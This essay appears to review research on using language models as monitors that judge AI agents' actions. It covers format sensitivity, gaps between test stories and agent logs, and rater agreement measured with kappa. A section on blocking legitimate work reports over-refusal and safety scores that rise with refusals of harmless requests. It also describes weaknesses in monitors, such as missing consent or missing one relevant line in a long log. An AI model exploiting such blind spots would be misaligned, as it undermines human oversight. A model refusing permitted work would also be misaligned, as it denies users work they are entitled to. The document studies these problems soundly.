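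The models had more trouble with contested subjects. With reasoning, they produced coherent curves for 89% of comparisons about life and species, but for only 43% of those about religion and 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. If monitors have the same weakness, they may be least consistent on questions where people disagree, although choosing between two statements is quite different from deciding whether to block an agent's command.

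### Acceptable answers and competence

A model might give acceptable answers to all of these questions without understanding them. A 2026 roadmap in *Nature*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is basing those answers on morally relevant considerations. One co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, told UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, that he thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it.

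One reason for doubt is that a model may have encountered the test questions, and experts' comments on them, during training. Another is that small changes in format can alter its answers. The roadmap describes models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. It recommends varying both relevant and irrelevant details in the questions. For example, lying to a spouse may be acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week should make no difference.

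Kilov and colleagues added irrelevant material and found that the models' lists stayed similar, but they didn't test whether changing a relevant fact would change the lists. A monitor needs to ignore irrelevant details and respond to relevant ones. When judging the deletion of a folder, for example, it should ignore the folder's colour label but change its verdict if the owner has agreed to the deletion. In the LPG experiment on edited policies, even the best model sometimes kept its old verdict after the relevant rule was removed.

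A company can partly avoid asking whether a monitor is competent by measuring its performance on the company's own traffic. If the monitor catches 95% of unauthorised deletions and rarely blocks anything else, the company may not care whether it understands property. But those figures apply only to cases like the ones in the test. Competence would give the company a reason to trust the monitor with new kinds of storage or requests, though Lazar's lab says competence is harder to prove than incompetence is to show.

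### From prepared stories to agent logs

*Discerning What Matters* describes most test stories as "pre-highlighted" because their writers have already picked out much of what is morally relevant. The writers leave out irrelevant details, use words such as "steal" and "lie", and usually end with a question that makes it clear a moral decision is needed. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also warn that existing tests may not assess the reasoning that real deployments require.

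By contrast, an agent's log may contain thousands of lines of commands and output, with one line showing that another team's account created the folder. The delete command contains a path and perhaps a date, but no word like "steal". The monitor has to find that one line, connect it with the command, and recognise that the user had no authority over the folder.

Kilov and colleagues put back some of the clutter by adding distractions, but the moral language remained. They had also used a dictionary of moral vocabulary to favour stories whose wording most clearly expressed the moral themes being tested. Their results are therefore good evidence that models can find moral features in a noisy story, but much weaker evidence that they can find them in a log.

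Video tests are somewhat better at measuring whether a model can pick out what matters, because images contain many irrelevant details. Zhu and Lazar cite EgoNormia, a test of social norms in video, on which leading models did far worse than people. Lazar thinks many of its multiple-choice questions have no single right answer. His group built an alternative from 190 annotated clips, but without a human baseline, it can't yet show how large the gap between models and people is.

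Lazar also proposes a test much more relevant to monitoring. Researchers would collect real agent logs in which something morally relevant had happened, and have people identify it with help from AI agents. They would then check whether a language model monitor could find it on its own. The test should also include logs in which nothing was wrong, since a monitor could otherwise do well by flagging everything.

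The closest existing evidence is Anthropic's test of auto mode on real unauthorised actions, where most of the misses the company examined came from misjudging consent. This suggests noticing may not always be the hardest part, at least when the system has already picked out the command to check. But the test didn't involve searching a long log.

### How far people and models agree about harm

A monitor's accuracy depends on whose labels count as correct. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

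κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. When Pattison and colleagues tested an early version of their dataset, two reviewers agreed on whether a case was usable 93% of the time. But each had approved about five cases in six, so they would have agreed on roughly 72% by chance. Kappa was therefore about 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

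Pattison and colleagues then compared GPT-5.4, which had classified the models' responses, with two human reviewers on 200 examples. They agreed closely on whether a response had helped the user, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.93, but much less on whether a refusal had cited some harm beyond breaking the rule, with kappas of 0.56 and 0.50. GPT-5.4 found such harm too often, but when it found none, the reviewers' consensus always agreed.

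A monitor that behaved this way would miss little but raise many false alarms. GPT-5.4 was classifying the reasons for a refusal, not deciding whether an agent's action was harmful, so the result is only indirect evidence about monitoring. But it shows that a model can be reliable on one question about a text and unreliable on another, so a company has to validate a monitor on each question it plans to ask.

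In *MoReBench*, two experts checked whether responses met particular criteria, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75. GPT-5, the best model judge, had an F1 score of 77.5% against the experts' labels in its worst category. Because the experts also disagreed with each other, some of the model's apparent errors may have been reasonable differences of opinion. The task resembles chain-of-thought monitoring, since the judge reads someone else's reasoning and answers a specific question about it.

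Agreement would probably be lower on borderline cases. Pattison and colleagues removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, so their results are weak evidence of how people or models would judge disputed cases. The *Nature* roadmap suggests developing separate tests for moral standards that are expected to vary between cultures and professions. For a monitor used in many countries, a single agreement figure could hide large differences in how well different groups' judgments match the labels.

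### Blocking legitimate work

Blocking harmless requests is also a failure of judgment, and a safety test that contains only harmful cases will not detect it. Pattison and colleagues cite a study of 32 models in which models with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.89. A developer could therefore raise a model's safety score partly by making it refuse more requests of all kinds.

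In 2026, Anthropic briefly restricted the use of its Claude Fable 5 model for cybersecurity and biology research, and some people objected. Lazar says their reactions illustrate what happens when AI systems that govern people's behaviour have too little normative competence.

The example shows that such restrictions can provoke opposition, but Lazar doesn't say how many legitimate requests they blocked or how many dangerous ones they stopped. It is also unclear what went wrong. A classifier might have mistaken harmless research for dangerous research, or correctly applied a rule that was too broad. It might also have been unable to distinguish a researcher from an attacker who sent the same message. Better judgment in the classifier would fix only the first problem. The second needs a narrower rule, and the third needs information about the user.

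Developers could separate these causes by testing controls on matched pairs, much as *Blind Refusal* pairs bad rules with fair ones. Two identically worded requests might come from a verified vaccine researcher and an anonymous account. For an agent, two logs could differ only in whether the folder's owner had approved the deletion. A good control should allow the verified or approved case and stop the other. If it stops both even though it has the relevant fact and its rules permit the first, its judgment is at fault.
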